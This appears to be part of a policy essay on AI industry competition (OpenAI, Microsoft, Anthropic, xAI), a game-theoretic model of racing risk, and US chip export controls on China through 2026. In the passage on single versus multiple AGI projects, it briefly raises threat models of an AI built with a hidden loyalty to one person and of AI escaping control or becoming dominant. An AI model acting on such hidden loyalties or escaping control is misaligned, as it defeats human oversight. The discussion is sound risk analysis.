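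Hardware on this scale needed more money than donors seemed likely to give, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted control at the start. He proposed that his influence on the board fall to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen members, but Brockman understood him to be set on 50 to 60 percent of the shares. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

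Musk replied within ten minutes that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. OpenAI also says in *The truth Elon left out* that the talks ended because it refused him full control, and that it rejected his offer to merge it into Tesla. In February 2018 Musk called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought the chance of becoming "a counterweight to Google" was small even with Tesla. He left the board that month. By December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero unless it raised billions of dollars a year.

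OpenAI set some limits on itself. In its Charter of April 2018, it promised not to concentrate power unduly, and said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and left the nonprofit's board in control. The American officials who helped China in 1979 had no comparable way to limit what China did once it grew strong. However, OpenAI's limits might not hold, since it could rewrite most of them itself.

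### Microsoft's investment

For a time, OpenAI rented computing from Google, the company it was meant to counterbalance. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move this computing to Microsoft, which two years earlier had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

Microsoft had its own reasons to worry about Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its founder, Bill Gates (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott had dismissed the AI laboratories while they competed at games, but changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language. Google had published the design of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own copy because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google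 had already had the model for at least six months, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott judged Microsoft "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, saying that it explained why he wanted to do the deal. Fortune (2024) reported that the exchange became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

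Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's main investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). He said Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft had set a target return of $92 billion in planning documents from early 2023.

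These documents describe Microsoft as a company that wanted to catch up and make money. Slowing Google was at most a welcome side effect. Nadella also saw that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft. In an April 2022 email reported by GeekWire, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

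### Anthropic, xAI and the lawsuit

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it soon attracted investment from OpenAI's larger competitors. In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion, and in November 2024 it promised another $4 billion. Amazon received a minority stake, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud supplier and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. Google committed up to $2 billion in October 2023. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and had no voting rights or board seat. Both investors presented the deals as a way to bring Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Neither gave restraining OpenAI as a reason, although a strong Anthropic limited what OpenAI and Microsoft could charge.

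These companies later became more closely linked. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million of its AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, so Google now sells compute to a company that competes with both OpenAI and Google. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a rival of its partner OpenAI, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A cloud company can profit from backing several laboratories at once without wanting any of them to slow down, so these deals are weak evidence of a strategy to restrain rivals, even where they have that effect.

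Musk was more open about wanting to balance the field. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would create a third option alongside Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI alliance. He founded xAI that year, and it raised about $12 billion in 2024. At xAI, Musk kept the control that his OpenAI co-founders had refused him in 2017. The company has since merged with SpaceX, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes.

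Musk also sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he had funded. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that a separate suit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking data-centre secrets by hiring xAI staff, had reached the appeals court after two dismissals.

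### Whether the counterweight worked

There is little sign that OpenAI slowed Google. OpenAI hired some researchers whom Google wanted and pushed up salaries, but Google could afford the higher salaries. Karpathy pointed out in 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses of about $250 million in 2016 were small beside its parent company's net income of roughly $20 billion. Competition seems to have made Google hurry. It announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023.

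The field did become less concentrated, at least among the companies that build frontier models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier. Apart from Google DeepMind, these are OpenAI itself and two companies founded by its former leaders and staff. Concentration elsewhere in the supply chain is harder to judge. The new companies got much of their compute from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing.

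Goldstein and Salib's argument also raises doubt about how much the counterweight was needed. Other scholars think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, because training a model costs a great deal and answering each question costs little. Goldstein and Salib reply that a follower can train an equally good model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. If that had also been true in the 2010s, Google would have faced competitors without Musk's help. But Scott's email describes a large, wealthy company struggling to copy a published model in 2019, so rivals may have needed more deliberate support then than they do now.

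OpenAI probably sped up AI development. One comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* argues that Musk's support for it greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. The strongest evidence is that Microsoft's billions paid for larger models and ChatGPT's success drew in many more investors. But companies were already racing to use more compute before OpenAI had much money. In emails from 2017, Sutskever described Google using a hundred times the usual compute to design one image classifier, and Facebook training a model on 256 processors at once. OpenAI may have changed the timing of public products more than that of research.

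No one can observe what would have happened without OpenAI. Google might have kept its best models to itself for years, or another company might have pushed it to release them in 2023. The judgement that the field became less concentrated is based on a count of companies, but judgements about speed depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

### A model of the danger in a race

An extra competitor can make AI more dangerous even if it doesn't change the leader's pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this effect using a game-theoretic model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

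Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

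The model is solved by finding the safety efforts from which no team would gain by departing alone. They depend on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(n·e).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)·e).
- If every team knows every skill, the most skilled team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill over the next team.

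If a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The last formula holds because, if the leader were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut its precautions and win. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
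| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, because a team with many rivals is less likely to win and so gains less from being careful. But when teams know only their own skill and hostility (e) is below 1/7, adding a third team reduces the danger, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can be more cautious.

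Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the risk. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. But knowing every team's skill is sometimes less dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to be careful.

The model estimates the danger of a race but includes no dates or speeds, so it cannot be used to judge whether OpenAI slowed Google. It is useful for assessing the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a project that was closer to AGI. If rivals believed that promise, hostility would fall. With two teams and full information, halving hostility from 1 to 0.5 cuts the danger from 67 to 42 percent. The quarrels between the founders raised hostility. The model also assumes a single winner and treats safety only as a disadvantage, whereas real companies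 can lose customers by selling unsafe products.

### One project or several

In the model, a single team poses no danger because it has no rivals and so no reason to cut corners. But the model includes only the danger of accidents. A lone developer that built a safe AI and used it to seize power would count as a success, even though this was the outcome Musk and his co-founders feared.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs this omitted danger against the danger of racing. Forethought thinks merging Western projects would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them and companies sometimes compete to look safer. A merged project might pull further ahead of China and so have more time to pause, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal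 the model. Forethought finds the effect on security unclear, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, because the merged project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, or to notice if someone had built an AI with a hidden loyalty to one person. The project would also depend more closely on the government. Its founders could write in checks and balances, but a powerful project could abandon those policies more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

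A common reply is that every additional project is another chance for someone to build an AI that escapes control, and one such system could be enough for catastrophe. More projects also give a thief more places to steal from, and breaching the least secure one may be enough. The first point is weaker if projects share methods and therefore fail in the same ways, or if one company's staff catch another's mistakes. It still matters, because companies can check each other only while people control the systems. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that superintelligent AI might let one state dominate the others, but could itself become dominant if it escaped control.

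The choice also depends on who would run the single project. People who trusted Hassabis more than Musk or Altman had little reason to want a rival to DeepMind, and some critics of OpenAI's founding take this view. But the founders' emails show that within two years of warning about Google, they were worried about one of themselves gaining absolute control, which suggests that good intentions at the start are a poor safeguard.

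OpenAI's founders also could not limit the field to two projects. Disputes and departures at OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI, and investors who wanted an alternative to the existing leaders were ready to fund both. Anyone who sets up a counterweight should therefore expect it to produce further competitors, and judge the danger by the larger field that may follow.

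## Chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to restrain China's AI capability growth mainly by denying it advanced chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and it has restricted sales of the machines Chinese factories would need to make them. It has changed how much it withholds several times.

### Why chips can be withheld

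Chips are easier to withhold than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia, whose chips most developers prefer, relies on TSMC of Taiwan to produce its designs. TSMC in turn needs machinery from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms. The chips must also be shipped to a data centre, and training a large model takes thousands of them.

Chinese firms, most importantly Huawei, also design AI chips. American rules bar TSMC and other foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips for these firms, so the chips have to be made in China. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the leading Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot get past a 7-nanometre process because the United States and its allies withhold the necessary equipment. The last Nvidia chip to use that process was the A100, released in 2020.

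A shortage of one component can limit production of the whole chip. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough memory.

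During the Cold War, a French firm could make a sale that Washington had forbidden an American firm to make. The chip rules make this harder because they also cover some goods made abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains that the United States acted alone in October 2022 but claimed authority over foreign products made with certain American technology or equipment. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

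### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. It set the limit for chips at about the level of the A100. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained the reasoning a few weeks earlier. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

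A policy of keeping a large lead is still restraint, because it assumes that the follower will keep advancing. But the administration had also determined that China's ability to develop or produce advanced chips at home was itself a threat to national security. A control meant to keep a country from ever making them is close to a monopoly strategy, and Chinese officials had reason to interpret it that way.

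The first chip rule was easy to get around. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia reduced only the data exchange speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The April 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS banned them in October 2023.

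The 2023 rule dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) reports that chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, a threshold that the A100 exceeds with just under 5,000. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP was high enough relative to their area, to stop buyers from combining many small uncontrolled chips to match a large controlled one.

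The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more types of chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024 BIS tightened the equipment controls again and added more than 140 entries to its trade blacklist. Its stated aim, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, was to limit China's ability to produce advanced technologies for itself.

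Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with another chip for China, the H20. It had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, or roughly 2,370 TPP. A lower tier of the rule began at 2,400 TPP for chips of its density. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 was weak at training, but its large memory bandwidth made it arguably better than the more powerful H100 at running finished models. Limits based on arithmetic speed therefore hindered the training of new models in China more than their use.

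The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese developers were short of compute and any American chips would have helped them. Beijing may instead have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that China will accept weaker chips and higher power use in return for a supply that no foreign government can cut off.

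On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. He still refused to allow sales of a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for certain chips, and it now reviews each case.

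McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more new computing power than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. There is no sign that sales approached that level. In April 2026 ChinaTalk could not confirm any H200 orders and described them as in regulatory limbo. In November, Singh wrote in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Nvidia had lost access to China's domestic market.

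### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that leaving this route open also let the American government see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved the market share of American cloud services, and allowed the government to threaten to cut off access later.

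On 16 November 2026, BIS posted a rule that closed much of this route. The rule took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued and its successor had declined to enforce.

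Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are China, Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

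The limit is low. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so a data centre passes the 12 million limit with its 758th H100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for newer chips and gets 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. McGuire put the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. H200s have the same TPP as H100s, so the limit allows less than 0.3 percent of Colossus's capacity.

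Splitting chips between linked sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule counts "linked data centres" as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers would be over the limit. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of just over a million H100s abroad. Keeping every site below the limit would require spreading that capacity across more than 1,350 separate data centres, each too small for a frontier training run.

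Sellers do most of the enforcement work. They must find out how a data centre operator checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. If the operator won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. Operators also need a licence if they buy chips for another purpose and later start serving Chinese customers above the limit.

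The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes an exception for users with American headquarters or an American parent if the seller files reports. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower export control status for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

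Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to BIS guidance of 1 December. BIS will decide each case separately and has not explained what it will look for. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a serious threat even without a fine to a company that needs new chips every year or two.

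The rule leaves two important routes open. A data centre can supply any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, as long as it reports doing so. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese developer could in principle rent those chips, although American authorities could monitor its activity much more easily there.

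The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, already applied to some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS applies this reading where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and that it wants violators to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that authority. The BIS announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

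### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk estimated China's AI compute in April 2026 by adding up chips from every source it could identify. It converted them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's maximum speed at 8-bit precision with that of an H100. This method ignores differences in memory and software, so it understates the H20 and may overstate Chinese chips.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
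|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers. A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the needs of Chinese models and their users, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve much guesswork. The range for the total comes from adding up all the low figures and all the high ones. If the errors are independent, the true range is narrower, because they are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

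The smuggling estimates are particularly weak. For 2024, ChinaTalk relied on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, whose median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation with 200,000 random draws and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That single case raised the estimate by 30 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on which smugglers the authorities catch.

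Sales figures for third countries may reflect smuggling to China, but they are hard to interpret. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in 2022 to $23.7 billion in 2024, according to Head Topics' *It's not just an affair. Nvidia's bigger issue could be chip smuggling*. But Nvidia records sales by billing address, and many customers use Singapore only for invoices. The chips that did go to South-East Asia may have been used by local customers, rented legally to Chinese customers, or smuggled into China.

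Rented chips are the largest category in the table and the hardest to count. ChinaTalk started with known projects, such as a cluster for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and used a multiplier to allow for undiscovered ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a lower estimate. It forecasts that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, who cites Nikkei Asia. The two estimates are barely compatible. ChinaTalk's figures would also give a quarter if rented compute were at the bottom of its range and everything else at its central value.

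ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre during training, and researchers in Beijing can wait an extra fraction of a second for results. Reports about individual Chinese developers also suggest that some train their main models abroad.

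### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The argument that China cannot soon replace these chips rests largely on McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. He took the performance of future chips from the plans both companies published in 2025 and multiplied it by assumed production. His median case for Huawei assumes production at the high end of public estimates, and his high case assumes twice that.

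| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's total compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei would make about 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2027 but only 2 percent as much computing power, compared with 1 percent in the median case. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to seventeen times in the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips had a lower TPP than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have struggled to make the 910C, and that TSMC may have made most of the silicon in it. TSMC produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in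 breach of the export controls.

These are forecasts, and actual production in 2026 may have differed. They also omit other Chinese manufacturers such as Alibaba and Cambricon, which account for more than a fifth of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. But the gap is too large for plausible corrections to close. McGuire's assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for Huawei to reach even a quarter of Nvidia's output in 2027. Published specifications also probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance.

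### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out access to them, has become the best-known suspected violator of the controls. It began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. By 2025 it was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Standart's *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития*. American and Singaporean officials suspected it was also sending chips into China.

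Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. In June American officials inspected a Megaspeed site, Singapore confiscated the passport of Alice Huang, whom it identified as the company's chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China.

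In November 2026 the American government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in court. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that the company calls its business lawful, and that Singapore found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with her. Some American officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese spy. Beijing rejects that claim, and the Justice Department has not concluded that it is true.

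The affair created much of the political pressure for the remote access rule, which BIS posted within a week of the resignation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed despite months of requests from other agencies. The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. If those chips stayed in Malaysia, Alibaba was renting them, which most of the industry had considered legal. An inspector who found the chips in their racks would have confirmed that nobody had smuggled them but learned little about who was using them.

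### What the loss of rented chips would cost developers

Among developers, Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model drew wide attention in July 2026, appears to have the most to lose. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the company who said it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. The article also described Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as missing a November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person partly blamed the delay on American companies' measures against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

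Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case. BIS may license some data centres, and smaller rentals remain legal. If each new model still came equally close to the frontier at release, doubling the interval between releases would raise the average age of Moonshot's latest model from three months to six, without necessarily doubling the company's lag. Moonshot would fall further behind if it also had to train smaller models than planned.

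The effect differs between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Losing every rented chip abroad would reduce China's total compute by 36 percent, on ChinaTalk's central figures. Under the lag formula, with compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold a year, a single cut of that size would add ln(2.84/1.82)/2.48 years, or a little over two months, to China's lag. The lasting effect would be larger if China could not replace the compute growth it had been getting from abroad.

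### A growing handicap or a spur to self-sufficiency

Companies with money at stake make many of the arguments about chip controls. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly argued that selling more chips there would benefit the United States. Nvidia has also opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, whose American users need chips to run them.

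Anthropic has been the most prominent AI company supporting export controls, and OpenAI has also supported them. Both compete with Chinese models that cost much less and have become popular with smaller American businesses. Chip controls raise those rivals' costs, in Salop and Scheffman's sense, and leave more chips for American buyers while Nvidia struggles to meet demand. Supporters or opponents of the controls could still be right about the effects, but their commercial interests are a reason to rely more on production figures and Chinese developers' behaviour than on either side's predictions.

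Supporters of the controls argue that China's disadvantage grows each year. According to McGuire, the compute behind frontier training runs has risen about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose chip supply grows more slowly falls further behind. In his median case, Huawei's output rises 2.5-fold in 2026 and doubles in 2027. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its servers. These cases are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence about the quality of Chinese models, because developers can find ways to use less compute. Z.AI claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

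Evidence also supports Graylin's objection that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips already supply about a third of the country's compute. DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, and Z.AI has been working with Huawei. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American models in the near term, but he expects China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

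It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and Chan describes a drive to localise nearly every part of the supply chain. Beijing's refusal of the H20 complicates the argument that open sales would have kept China dependent. If Beijing was really trying to protect Huawei, American sales would not have removed China's desire for self-sufficiency. If Beijing was bluffing to get better chips, Chinese firms still wanted American chips badly enough to make the bluff worthwhile.

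Withholding Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost, but withholding chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many of them it can serve. The push toward self-sufficiency would be most dangerous for the United States if it banned chips but allowed equipment sales, because Chinese manufacturers would then have both a protected market and the means to supply it. With controls on both chips and equipment, China can still develop its own machines, but this is slower and less certain than buying them. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs near the frontier.

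A separate objection is that the United States loses influence when Chinese developers stop using American products. Singh reports that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, to train their mainstream models. This is partly because they could still rent or smuggle the hardware, so their dependence during four years of loose controls does not show that they would stay dependent under strict ones. The November rule may push companies towards Huawei faster than the earlier bans did. It also gives up some of the leverage that the Carnegie Endowment saw in leaving the rental route open, unless Washington is willing to trade licences for concessions.

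The rule may strengthen or weaken American influence over other countries. Data-centre owners in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, although a few weeks of prices are not enough to establish that the rule was responsible. Those owners and their governments have reason to resent a rule that Washington claims has applied since 2023, but China has had little to offer them instead. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company both owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China, which he attributed mainly to the shortage of chips.

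## Supplying chips to partner states

The United States also influences how many advanced chips reach countries other than China, and has tried to use those sales to restrain China indirectly. The Biden administration planned to ration chips across most of the world and give more to buyers who accepted American conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rationing plan and negotiates with individual governments instead. So far its deals have done more to win customers for American companies than to create new competitors for Chinese companies.

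### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and sorted countries into three groups. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the top group, including Japan, Britain and South Korea. These countries could buy chips with few restrictions. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 25 embargoed destinations, notably China, could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, could buy chips up to a limit.

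Each country in this middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts this at about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota.

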